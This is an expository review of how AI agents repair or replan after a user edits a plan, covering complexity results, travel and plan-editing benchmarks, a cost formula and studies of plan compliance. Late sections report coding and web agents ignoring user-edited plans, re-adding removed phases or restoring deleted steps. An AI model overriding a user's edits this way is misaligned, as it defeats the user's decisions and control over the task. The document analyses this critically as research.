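*On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy* (Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau) argues that repair can require less search than replanning when a planner stores the decisions behind a plan. Such a planner replays the old decisions on the new problem until one no longer applies, then plans normally. If a planner has *b* options at each of *m* decisions, it may have to explore about *b*ᵐ partial plans. If *k* replayed decisions remain in the final plan, the number falls to about *b*ᵐ⁻ᵏ. With three options and eight decisions, keeping five decisions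 reduces the search from 6,561 partial plans to 27. In the worst case, no replayed decision remains and the search is as large as before.

Nebel and Koehler's own experiments had mixed results. They used a program called SPA to adapt stored plans for stacking blocks. When the old and new problems were most alike, reuse never took longer than planning from scratch. When they were less alike, modifying the plan sometimes took more than five times as long. Part of the time spent on reuse went to matching the objects in the stored plan with those in the new problem. An agent repairing its current plan avoids most of that matching because it is still dealing with the same date, guests and caterer.

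Even a repair that adds only a few steps can be hard to find. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider, 2013) shows that limiting the number of added steps doesn't make the problem tractable, because the planner may have many actions to choose from. If four steps of the workshop plan remain and the agent's library has 50 actions, there are 250 ways to insert one action but about 4.4 million ways to insert three. With only five actions in the library, there are 4,375 ways to insert three.

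De Haan and colleagues prove that a small set of usable actions makes the problem tractable if all the new steps go before or after the reused part of the plan. If new steps can also go in between, none of the limits they studied makes it tractable, even in combination. After the user deletes the venue booking, the question about the company room's address can go before all four remaining steps, so this repair is the easier kind. The agent could make the search easier still by first listing the actions that supply a venue or an address.

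### Repair and replanning on the same trips

In the travel study by Yuan and colleagues, three methods revised the same itineraries:

- **Full replanning:** a language model extracts the requirements from the traveller's request, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a new itinerary. The solver makes no attempt to keep the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** IPyHOPPER, which redoes the failed task before trying larger ones, works without a language model and has five minutes per trip.
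- **Local editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the itinerary, using a method adapted from a travel dataset called iTIMO.

The researchers tested 500 trips with a single disruption, such as a cancelled flight. Of these, 375 had a solution. The other 125 had none, because the traveller required a hotel that was no longer available. On those trips, a method succeeded if it recognised the conflict. Another 200 trips, all with solutions, had two or three disruptions at once. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The figures for edits and preservation cover successful repairs only.

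| Disruptions | Method | Success | Average edits | Original slots preserved | Average tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 1,369 | 3.9 s |
| Single | IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 0 | 2.0 s |
| Single | Local editing | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 23,469 | 13.0 s |
| Compound | Full replanning | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% | 1,594 | 4.5 s |
| Compound | IPyHOPPER | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% | 0 | 2.3 s |
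| Compound | Local editing | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% | 67,631 | 30.8 s |

On single disruptions, replanning succeeded on one more trip than IPyHOPPER, which is too small a difference to justify preferring it. But replanning made far more edits. On the 346 trips that both methods repaired, it averaged 6.8 edits and IPyHOPPER averaged 1.0. Because both averages cover the same trips, the gap doesn't come from the methods succeeding on different ones.

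On compound disruptions, replanning repaired 186 trips and IPyHOPPER repaired 178. The difference comes entirely from trips that lost both a flight and an attraction. These trips may need changes in several places, because a replacement flight can arrive too late for a planned visit. But a lead of eight trips is small, and each combination of disruptions used different itineraries.

IPyHOPPER also ran out of time on 12 compound trips. These trips account for 18 seconds of its 20.2-second average, while its median was 2.3 seconds. An agent could therefore avoid most of the waiting by giving repair a few seconds and replanning if it hasn't finished.

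Replanning did better than IPyHOPPER only with Gemini. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, replanning succeeded on 84.6% of single disruptions and 85.5% of compound ones; with Qwen 3.8 Flash, it succeeded on 91.0% and 84.0%. The solver was the same each time, so the results probably differed because some models extracted the traveller's requirements more accurately than others. Local editing made roughly one edit but used about 17 times as many tokens as replanning.

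The study probably overstates how much an itinerary has to change when an agent replans. Its replanner wasn't told to stay close to the old itinerary, whereas RESA can search for a new plan while minimising its distance from the old one. The methods also differed in their time limits, candidate options and use of language models, so Yuan and colleagues don't attribute the results to repair or replanning alone.

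The disruptions were unavailable flights, hotels and attractions, not user edits, and none of the travellers had set off. The study can therefore show how much of a plan each method preserves, but not whether that method would keep a user's edit.

### A formula for the choice

Tewari proposes a formula for deciding when to repair. The formula is best read as algebra that anyone can check, because the paper includes no experiments with working agents. Its 1.6 million numerical evaluations test whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, and its comparison with the travel study is qualitative, with no parameters fitted to the data. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possible investments that the paper's themes could affect.

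Let *V* be the value of the best plan available after the edit. The net value of each option is *V* minus its costs:

- Replanning: *V* − *c*ₚ − *σnδ*ₚ
- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − *σnδ*ᵣ(*d*)

Subtracting the first from the second removes *V*. Repair is better when

(*c*ₚ − *c*ᵣ(*d*)) − Δ(*d*) + *σn*(*δ*ₚ − *δ*ᵣ(*d*)) > 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | Number of pending steps |
| *d* | Share of the pending steps that are in the downstream set |
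| *c*ₚ | Cost of replanning, in computing and delay |
| *c*ᵣ(*d*) | Cost of repairing that much damage |
| Δ(*d*) | How much less the repaired plan is worth than the best new plan |
| *δ*ₚ | Plan distance per pending step after replanning |
| *δ*ᵣ(*d*) | Plan distance per pending step after repair |
| *σ* | The stability price: the cost of each unit of plan distance |

The costs need a common unit, such as minutes of the user's time. After an edit, the agent should measure distance from the edited plan and consider only plans that keep the edit, because *σ* gives every change the same weight, including one that undoes the user's edit.

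Tewari assumes that as damage increases, repair takes more resources, produces a worse plan and changes more of the original. The left side of the formula therefore falls as *d* rises and can cross zero only once. The agent should repair the plan when *d* is below that point and replan when it is above. If neither plan is worth the resources it would take, the agent should abandon the goal or hand it over to a person.

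For the workshop plan, take these made-up values: *n* = 5, *c*ₚ = 4, *c*ᵣ = 5*d*, Δ = 3*d*, *δ*ₚ = 0.8 and *δ*ᵣ = 0.5*d*. If the user rewrites step 6, the invitation draft, the downstream set contains three of the five pending steps, so *d* = 0.6 and the left side becomes

(4 − 3) − 1.8 + 5*σ*(0.8 − 0.3) = −0.8 + 2.5*σ*

If nobody minds changes to the plan (*σ* = 0), the result is −0.8 and the agent should replan. If each unit of distance costs 0.5, the result is +0.45 and it should repair. The break-even price is 0.32. The same calculation for each pending step gives:

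| Rewritten step | *d* | Result at *σ* = 0 | Result at *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Book a venue | 1.0 | −4.00 | −3.25 |
| 5. Book a caterer | 0.2 | +2.40 | +4.15 |
| 6. Draft the invitation | 0.6 | −0.80 | +0.45 |
| 7. Send the invitation | 0.4 | +0.80 | +2.30 |
| 8. Book hotel rooms | 0.2 | +2.40 | +4.15 |

The choice between these two prices matters only for step 6. For step 4, replanning is better at both prices if the edit affects the whole downstream set, but that set is only an upper bound on the damage. If the user replaces the venue booking with the company's own room, *d* may be closer to 0.2, and repair is then clearly better. An agent that applies the formula before looking for a substitute will replan too often.

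Looking for a substitute also takes effort, and the same model can estimate when that effort is worthwhile. Suppose *σ* = 0.5 and the agent thinks *d* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. Repair would then beat replanning by 4.15 or lose to it by 3.25, an average gain of 0.45. If the agent finds out *d* first, it can repair in the first case and replan in the second, for an average gain of 2.075. The information is therefore worth up to 1.625 units, so asking the user a short question about the room could be worthwhile. The answer would have no value for this decision if both values of *d* led to the same choice.

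### What the formula assumes about repair

Tewari assumes that a small repair takes less computation than a large one, but this depends on how the agent carries out the repair. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) compares ways of choosing which part of a broken plan to give a language model. The model needed 1,389 tokens per successful repair when it received only the part that the method identified as the source of the failure, and 10,333 when it received the entire plan. An agent that gives the model the whole plan for every small edit may therefore lose much of the saving. Tewari acknowledges that the computation needed may barely depend on the extent of the damage if each repair takes one call to a language model.

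The other assumption, that repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does, may not hold for language models, because they don't always leave the rest of a plan alone. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) examines 142 failed runs on simulated household tasks and a crafting game, in which the agent had completed at least one step. Depending on the model and the task, only 38% to 74% of the repaired plans were both readable by the software and kept every completed step unchanged. The test compared the text of the plans and then ran the repaired ones from the beginning, so it doesn't show that agents lost finished work. But the result is a reason to measure *δ*ᵣ instead of assuming it is small.

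A user may also edit the plan several times. For repeated disruptions, Tewari adds a "patch debt", a penalty that grows with each repair since the last new plan. The agent keeps repairing until the debt outweighs the extra burden of replanning, then makes a new plan. Whether debt builds up this way depends on the repairs. Adding a special case to the workshop plan after every edit could make the plan harder to change, whereas removing a redundant booking could simplify it. Tewari recognises that repairs which reorganise a plan can reduce the debt.

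### When replanning costs almost nothing

As language models become cheaper, *c*ₚ falls. Tewari shows that if replanning is free and *σ* is zero, the best policy in the model is to replan after every disturbance, as long as a new plan is worth more than giving up. When replanning is free, only the price of changing the plan can justify repair. In the workshop example, reducing *c*ₚ from 4 to 0 raises the break-even price for step 6 from 0.32 to 1.92.

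But this calculation leaves the cost of repair unchanged. If the same language model does both the repair and the replanning, a cheaper model should reduce both costs. If both were free, the break-even price would be 0.72, and the decision would depend on whether replanning improves the plan enough to justify the extra changes.

A new plan may be better than a repaired one because it can use what the agent has learned since it wrote the old plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes agents that explored websites and then revised their plans. After the revision, the share of perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals with the new plans. A repair that changes only the damaged part might miss such improvements elsewhere.

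Replanning can fail even when computing costs nothing, and an extended version of Tewari's model includes that chance. Suppose a successful plan is worth 20 units more than giving up. Ignoring the price of changes, a 10% chance of failure then adds 2 units to the cost of replanning, half the computing cost in the workshop example. An agent can still replan after a failed repair, but in this model it has to give up if replanning fails. The chance of failure can therefore favor repair even when the two methods are equally reliable. If each fails 10% of the time, the result for step 6 at *σ* = 0 rises from −0.8 to +0.78, and the agent should repair. In the travel study, repair and replanning were almost equally reliable on single disruptions with Gemini, but repair was clearly more reliable with DeepSeek.

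When the agent has enough computing power, it can also make both a repaired plan and a new one, check that each works and keeps the user's edit, and compare them. It can then measure how far each plan is from the edited one instead of predicting it. On the single-disruption trips that both methods repaired, the new itinerary involved 5.8 more edits on average than the repaired one. An agent with both itineraries could judge whether the new one was enough of an improvement to justify the extra changes, but it would still need to know how much they would inconvenience the user.

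### Estimating the cost of changes

Tewari calls *σ* a "policy knob" that the people deploying an agent have to set, and gives no method for measuring it. In the workshop example, if one unit of cost is a minute of the user's time, the break-even *σ* of 0.32 is about 19 seconds per unit of distance. Noticing a new title might take the user less time, and checking a booking would take more. A small error in the estimate could therefore reverse the decision for step 6, but not for the caterer booking, where repair is better even if *σ* is zero.

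If the user has to open and approve the revised plan whichever method the agent uses, the fixed time this takes doesn't affect the choice between repair and replanning. Only the extra time for reviewing each change favours repair. To estimate *σ*, a developer would therefore need to compare approval times for plans with few and many changes, not just measure how long users take to approve plans.

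Approval times also wouldn't reflect how much a changed plan disrupts other people. Babli and colleagues found that plans that differ equally from the original can disrupt other agents to different degrees, so applying the same penalty to every changed step is too crude. A more useful model would set a separate penalty for breaking each commitment and update it as people come to rely on the plan.

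## How language models revise a plan on request

When the user asks for a change, most language-model agents pass the plan and the request to a language model, because they have no library of actions with stated preconditions and effects for a classical planner to search. The result depends on how much of the plan the model receives and on whether it returns a whole plan, part of one, or a list of changes. In the fullest comparison so far, rewriting the whole plan worked better than the two methods that change less of it.

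### What the model receives and returns

He and colleagues compared three methods using AMBIPOM, their plan-editing prototype.

| Method | The model receives | The model returns | How the result enters the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-plan regeneration | The whole plan, the conversation and the request | A whole plan | It replaces the old plan |
| Targeted revision | The selected steps, their connections to the rest of the plan, and the request | New versions of those steps | Software fits them back in and checks that the connections match |
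| Edit-sequence revision | The whole plan and the request | A list of operations, such as adding a step or merging two | Software applies the operations one at a time |

Suppose step 5 of a workshop plan has a caterer provide lunch, and the user wants the canteen to do it instead. With regeneration, the model writes every step again, including the unchanged ones. With targeted revision, it receives only step 5 and the fact that this step needs a venue, and returns a replacement. With an edit sequence, it returns a single instruction to change the description of step 5.

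A language model that regenerates a plan has the old one in its prompt and can copy from it, unlike the full replanner in the travel study by Yuan and colleagues, which ignored the old itinerary. AMBIPOM's prompt even includes an instruction to fix the existing plan. The result may therefore look like a repair, although nothing guarantees that the model will copy the steps that should stay.

Targeted revision guarantees that steps outside the selected part stay the same, because the model never touches them. He and colleagues also leave the full plan and the conversation out of the prompt, since irrelevant details can lead the model to break the required format. The model may add, remove or rearrange steps within the selected part, but every input and output that links this part to an outside step must keep its name and stay connected to the same step.

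Programmers who use models to edit code face a similar choice between full rewrites and patches. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes full rewriting as more natural for a language model, because it resembles the model's training, but wasteful, because the model repeats all the unchanged code. A patch is shorter, but it fails if the text that marks its place is missing or occurs more than once.

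### The AMBIPOM benchmark

He et al. started with 200 correct plans. Fifty were for arithmetic word problems, and the rest were for questions that require several web searches, such as the average number of chapters in a series of books. Each plan had at least five steps and five links. They then made 1,150 broken versions by reversing changes a user might ask for, and paired each with a request that would restore the correct plan. For example, they removed a step and asked the model to add it.

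GPT-4o revised the plans in response to requests for seven operations: adding a step, changing a step's description, assigning a step to a different agent, merging steps that run either in sequence or in parallel, and splitting a step into either sequential or parallel ones.

Three of the four measures compare plans: graph edit distance from the correct plan, the similarity of the step descriptions, and the stability of the untargeted steps. The fourth, execution accuracy, is the share of revised plans that produce the right answer when agents carry them out. He and colleagues used only the arithmetic problems to measure execution accuracy and to test edit sequences.

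Regeneration left between 97% and 100% of the untargeted steps unchanged, depending on the operation, while the other two methods left all of them unchanged. The descriptions were almost equally close to the correct ones under every method. Execution accuracy differed far more:

| Requested change | Regeneration | Targeted revision | Targeted revision with the full plan shown | Edit sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
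| Add a step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| Change a description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Change the agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Merge sequential steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 37.0% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

Regeneration's score of 84.0% is probably close to the best possible. Edit sequences that changed only the agent restored the correct plans exactly, but those plans gave the right answer only 86% of the time. The remaining errors must have come from the agents carrying out the steps.

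The 55.3% average for edit sequences, by contrast, is too high because it excludes 53 of the 250 sequences (21%), which contained an operation that the software could not apply. Counting them as failures lowers the average to about 44%. The same correction barely changes the result for targeted revision, because nearly all of its revisions fitted back into the plan.

### Why the smaller revisions broke plans

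Targeted revision did about as well as regeneration when the connections between steps stayed simple. It failed mainly when the user wanted to add a step or merge parallel steps, both of which can change which steps supply inputs to others. The connections between the selected part and the rest of the plan have to stay the same, so a new step can use an output from elsewhere in the plan only if that output already enters the selected part.

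In the workshop plan, for example, the user deletes the venue booking, then selects the caterer booking and the invitation (steps 5 and 6) and explains that the workshop will be in the company's own room. The model can add a step that asks for the room's address. But both selected steps also need the date, which used to reach them from step 2 through the venue booking. No link now brings the date into the selected part, and the rules forbid the model from adding one. The revised part could look complete and still produce an invitation without a date.

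Showing the model the full plan raised accuracy when the boundary was fixed. He and colleagues also let the model change the boundary. More revisions then fitted back into the plan, but accuracy fell to 18.7% without the full plan and 50.6% with it. The worst results came when the model split a step into parallel ones without seeing the full plan. Its graphs were then about 17 changes away from the correct version on average, compared with 0.16 when the boundary was fixed. A revision that fits can therefore be worse than one the software rejects, because after a rejection the agent at least knows to try something else.

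Edit sequences also fail because each operation applies to the plan as the previous ones left it, so the model has to keep track of the current plan without having it written out. If it merges steps 5 and 6 of the workshop plan into a new step and then tries to reword step 6, the second operation refers to a step that no longer exists. Even if every later operation runs, an early mistake can leave a plan that gives the wrong result. Only 54% of the sequences for merging sequential steps could run to the end, and 37% of the plans they produced gave the right answer. All the sequences that changed a step's agent ran successfully.

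He and colleagues also tested 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written by itself, with GPT-5.4 playing the user. Twenty of the plans gave the right answer after regeneration, compared with one after targeted revision. The faults were often spread across the plan, and targeted revision required GPT-5.4 to first select the part to revise. A person who edits a step has already marked where the change begins, but may not know which later steps it affects. Selecting every later step that depends on the edited one, directly or indirectly, would help, although the example above shows that the revision may also need something from an earlier step.

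The choice of method could therefore depend on the edit. If the user rewords a step without changing what it needs or provides, a targeted revision or a single operation is safe and leaves the other steps unchanged. If the edit changes how steps connect, regeneration is more likely to produce a workable plan, but the agent then has to check the other steps for unwanted changes. An agent could also combine methods, much as participants in AMBIPOM's user study followed broad requests with small manual fixes.

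These results may not carry over to current models, because GPT-4o is old and newer models are probably better at keeping track of a changing plan. In the same study, GPT-5-mini wrote five faulty plans out of 200, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 67, including 16 that the software could not read.

### Deletions and their consequences

AMBIPOM's benchmark does not include deleting or moving a step. Its requests also specify what to change, so the model rarely has to work out the consequences itself. By contrast, a user who deletes the venue booking from an event plan gives no instructions about the caterer or the invitation.

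*BPMN Assistant* (Licardo, Tanković and Etinger, 2025) describes a tool for editing business process diagrams. The language model calls functions that add, delete, move or update a step, or redirect a branch. When the model deletes a step, the software joins the steps on either side. The software also checks the result and returns any error to the model for another attempt.

With every model tested, this method did at least as well on 40 editing requests as regenerating the whole diagram. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 50% of requests with the functions and 8% with regeneration, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 85% with both. The average response took 20 seconds with the functions and 36 with regeneration. The ranking of the two methods is the reverse of AMBIPOM's, but they also used different file formats. With the functions, the model worked on a compact description of the process, while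 for regeneration it had to write a long XML file from a prompt with much less guidance. Some of the difference probably comes from XML errors, which would not arise in a plan written as a short list.

Connecting the steps on either side of a deleted step keeps the diagram in one piece, but it does not replace what the deleted step supplied. For example, if the software removed the venue booking and connected the shortlist directly to the caterer booking, the diagram would pass a check for broken connections, but the caterer would have no address.

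*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tests whether models can find the other changes that an edit requires. In each of 150 examples, a user and a model build up a document through conversation, such as an itinerary or a project schedule, and the user then asks for one local change. The model returns a list of operations that replace, add or remove items, and it succeeds only if the resulting document exactly matches the correct one. In one scenario, the user removes a task from a schedule. The model then has to link the task after it to the task before it, move later tasks to earlier dates, and correct the number of tasks and the end date.

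Six models from 2025 and 2026 got between 68.3% and 93.0% of the test examples right on the first attempt when the prompt included both the document and the conversation. They most often erred by missing a change that the edit required. After a deletion, an agent using this method should therefore check more carefully for steps it overlooked than for steps it changed unnecessarily.

Some of the information a model needs may be only in the conversation. In one of Kikuta's examples, a traveller asks to check into a hotel three days after the trip begins, and the itinerary records only the resulting date. If the start of the trip moves, the itinerary alone doesn't show whether the hotel date should move too. Giving the larger Qwen model the conversation as well as the document raised its success rate from 81.7% to 90.3%. AMBIPOM's targeted revision leaves the conversation out, so it would lose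 this information unless the agent had stored the dependency in the plan.

A model's success rate rose by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points when it wrote four sets of changes and chose the best, instead of writing only one. A quicker method is to write three sets and keep the one whose result differs least from the others. Accepting only changes that appeared in all five of a model's attempts made the results much worse, because a necessary change was rejected if even one attempt missed it.

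Kikuta did not test regeneration, so the results cannot show which method is better. Kikuta also used synthetic conversations and designed each example to have one correct answer. A real deletion may have several correct answers, depending on what the user meant, and more attempts by the same model cannot reveal which is right.

An operation can run without an error and still change the wrong thing. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, examines model-written patches for configuration files. A strict patching program rejected almost all of them. A more tolerant one applied 96%, but put about one in seven in the wrong place without reporting an error. Davineni proposes that the model name a field and its new value, and that ordinary software make the change or reject it. Permanent step identifiers can serve the same purpose in plans. Without them, if an interface renumbers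 the workshop plan after the user deletes step 4, an instruction to change "step 5" will alter the invitation instead of the caterer booking.

Regeneration can also introduce silent errors, which can accumulate over repeated edits. If each regeneration leaves a given step unchanged 98% of the time, roughly the rate in AMBIPOM's benchmark, and the changes are independent, the step has about an 82% chance of surviving ten regenerations. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) finds that the form of damage from repeated editing depends on the model. Deleted content accounted for 70–73% of the damage with weaker models but only 22–27% with Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, which mostly altered content instead. A user is more likely to notice a missing caterer booking than one changed from 45 guests to 40. Using software to compare the plans after each regeneration would catch both errors.

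### Revising a plan during a run

Agents also revise plans when they run into trouble, not only when someone asks. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tests this on 104 tasks on live websites. After a failure, the model receives the old plan, the history of its actions and a description of what went wrong. If it decides the plan is worth saving, it lists only the remaining steps. Otherwise, it writes a new plan from the beginning.

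After one such revision, the plans agreed less with plans based on human annotations, but the agents completed more subgoals. In the ordinary-language plans, the share of steps with no counterpart in the human plan rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. In the formal plans, the share of the human plan's steps that were missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of that second increase may be an artefact of the prompt, which told the model to leave out completed steps if it kept the old plan.

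The agents never saw the human plans, so they did not overrule anyone. But the result suggests that task success can be a misleading way to judge a revision of an edited plan, because an agent could complete more of its subgoals by restoring what the user deleted. The agent needs a list of the user's edits in its prompt before it replans, and the new plan needs to be checked against that list.

Letting an agent rewrite more of its plan does not always help, even with the agent's own goals. In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) paused agents that were running programs they had written. From the same point, the agent could continue unchanged, edit the details of the next tool call, or replace the rest of the program. In one task, however, a program read student records one at a time and risked running out of tool calls. Replacing the loop with batch reads could solve this, but editing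 the next call could not.

Agents that could replace the rest of their program completed 15 or 16 of 20 file-handling tasks when a slower reasoning model reviewed the work, and between 10 and 13 with a faster reviewer. Agents that continued with the program unchanged completed 13. On 585 tasks involving everyday apps, agents completed 416 with replacement allowed and 414 with the program unchanged.

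Ning and colleagues also replayed two failed runs of an agent organising files. In both, the agent had already written a replacement program that would have worked, but it revised the program again before it could finish. An agent that has repaired a plan after a user's edit should likewise let the repair run unless new information gives it a reason to stop, because each further review could undo the edit.

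### Rewriting a plan in place

An ordinary language model usually revises a plan by adding the new version to the end of its context, where the old version also remains. *DIFFUPLAN* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) presents an agent that keeps only one plan and rewrites parts of it in place. The agent uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Most language models write from left to right, so each word can depend only on the words before it.

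The agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its plan is a numbered list of smaller questions, with placeholders for answers it does not have yet. For a question about a 2009 film featuring an actor from *Bad Samaritan*, the first step is to find the main actors and the second is to find the film. A revision then goes through four stages:

1. The agent finds new information and names the placeholder or steps to change.
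2. Software blanks out that text and leaves the rest of the plan as it was.
3. The model fills the blanks, using both the surrounding plan and the search results that came later.
4. Software puts the new text in the old position and copies any new answer to every other place with the same placeholder.

In this example, the agent puts two actors' names into the second step. A search shows that one of them made a film set in Belfast but does not give its title, so the agent rewrites the second step to ask for the film's title and leaves the first step unchanged.

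Zhou and colleagues trained agents on the same data, with and without the ability to rewrite the plan in place, and tested them on 1,625 questions. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. Rewriting in place raised the diffusion model's average score from 47.8 to 50.2. A closely related left-to-right model improved only from 49.5 to 50.0, although software also wrote its revisions into a single plan. With rewriting, both models produced about a sixth less text.

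The diffusion model's gain was 7.1 points on the 272 questions for which the comparison agent, which appended its revisions, had requested a plan change, and 0.2 points on the rest. This suggests that being able to use later information when rewriting earlier text matters more than removing the old version. However, the study used one diffusion model and short plans for answering questions, and the changes were prompted by new evidence, not by a user.

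The placeholders would suit some edits to the workshop plan. If steps 5 and 6 both referred to the same placeholder for the venue, the user could name the company's room once and the software would fill it in for both. Deletion is harder because DiffuPlan can replace text only with text of the same length or longer. Software would have to remove the step and then blank out the later steps that relied on it so the model could rewrite them.

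## Whether agents act on a changed plan

An agent can have a correctly revised plan and still not follow it. Most agents keep the plan as text in the language model's context and choose one action at a time, so nothing forces the next action to match the next step. Suppose the user has deleted the venue booking from the workshop plan, and the caterer's website then requires an address. The agent might book a venue anyway, because organising a workshop usually involves booking one.

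In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents plans with phases removed, added or moved, and measured how closely the agents followed them. They examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, change and test code. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all well behind today's best. Most results come from 497 real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test set.

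### A score for following the plan

The standard plan has four phases. The agent finds and reads the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), changes the code (patch) and tests the change (validation). Software labels each action with its phase, and on a sample of 320 actions its labels matched those of two human annotators almost perfectly. The score combines three ratios:

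- **Coverage:** the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- **Order:** the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Fidelity:** the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does a kind of work that the plan leaves out.

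The compliance score is their geometric mean:

*score* = ∛(*coverage* × *order* × *fidelity*)

In one failed run, the agent started reproducing the bug at step 1, reading the code at step 5, changing it at step 8 and testing the change at step 10. It covered all four phases, so coverage is 1. Only three of them (reproduction, patch and validation) first occur in the planned order, so order is 3/4. If the agent did no other kind of work, fidelity is 1 and the score is ∛0.75, or 0.91. In another failed run, the agent only read the code and changed it before submitting the result. Coverage and order are both 2/4, and the score is 0.63.

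The score can stay high even when an agent ignores a change. If the plan has no reproduction phase and the agent carries out all four standard phases anyway, coverage and order are both 1, fidelity is 3/4, and the score is again 0.91, although edit preservation would be zero. An average compliance of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that agents obeyed 90% of the changes.

### Removed, added and moved phases

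| Change to the standard plan | What the agents did | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug anyway; the DeepSeek models rarely did | Fewer with all four models |
| Validation removed | Some runs still included validation | Far fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small ran them, but Devstral-small ran the first set after navigation; DeepSeek-V3 often left phases out | Little change with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, fewer with the DeepSeek models |
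| Summary of changes added at the end | Compliance barely changed, except with DeepSeek-R1 | Little change, except with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved ahead of reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch; Devstral-small kept the old order | Fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, no real change with DeepSeek-V3 |

DeepSeek-R1's results show little about plans because the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format. These errors ended 349 runs when the plan had no reproduction phase and 413 runs when the plan had an added summary.

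The other models tended to fall back on behavior learned in training. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still followed much of the standard workflow and solved only slightly fewer problems. When the plan left out only reproduction, they reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan and solved even fewer problems. Removing the step therefore had some effect, but less than a user who deleted it would expect. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan.

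Each of these agents started with a shorter plan and no sign that a phase had been removed. An agent that reproduced the bug was adding a step that seemed useful, not defying an instruction. If an agent restored the venue booking after the user deleted it, it would be overriding the user's decision. Telling the agent that the user has ruled out the booking might work better than only deleting it from the plan, but the experiment did not compare the two.

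The labelling rule makes the results for the new order harder to interpret. A newly written test counts as reproduction if it comes before the first change to the code, and as validation if it comes after. Unless the software used a different rule for this plan, an agent that followed the new order could appear to have skipped reproduction. Devstral-small more clearly failed to follow the new order. In the runs that solved the problem, it covered 99% of the phases but had an order score of 0.75, the score one misplaced phase produces. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 problems with the new order and 191 with the old one, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only problems on which three runs with the standard plan had all ended the same way.

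Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan more closely in the runs that solved the problem, but the other two models showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems, where the bug report already contained enough information. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance to monitor agents instead of maximising it. That is sensible when the agent skips a step it planned itself, but skipping a step the user added, such as having a colleague check the invitation, overrules the user even if the invitation turns out fine.

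The researchers repeated the experiment on a harder test set, SWE-bench Pro, where average compliance fell by 13%. But this comparison covers only 31 problems, which they chose because at least one of the models had solved them with the standard plan. That choice favours the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

### Reminders, longer plans and enforcement

The plan takes up a shrinking share of the context as an agent adds files, error messages and its own reasoning. To counter this, Liu and colleagues inserted the standard plan again every five steps. Compliance rose with DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same with the other three models, while all four solved more problems. The plan they repeated had not changed. After an edit, the reminder has to contain the edited version, because repeating the original would show the agent the venue booking again every five steps.

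Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves, and more often when the plan is long. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B or Gemma-4-26B wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time, with the plan in their context. A run counted as faithful only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, with other actions allowed in between.

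| Tasks | Share of runs that kept to the plan, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Tasks on recorded web pages (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Tasks on working copies of websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

On the household tasks, agents kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and about 1% or less of those with eight to ten. Longer plans give agents more chances to miss a step, which explains some of this decline. But if agents were equally reliable at every step, a rate of 37–50% for short plans would imply roughly 13–25% for plans twice as long. The actual decline was much steeper, although some groups of long plans were small.

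These percentages are rough. On 100 household runs, the checking software agreed only weakly with two human annotators, scoring 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about as weakly, at 0.35. It is often unclear whether a series of actions carries out a step written in prose.

Language models can also check whether an agent followed its plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for this and another to judge whether the plan was good. The first compares the run with every planned or replanned step, so a developer could give it the user's edited plan. Together with judges for other kinds of failure, these models found 95% of the errors that human experts had marked in 59 test runs. An agent that faithfully carries out a user's mistaken edit should score well on following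 its plan and badly on plan quality.

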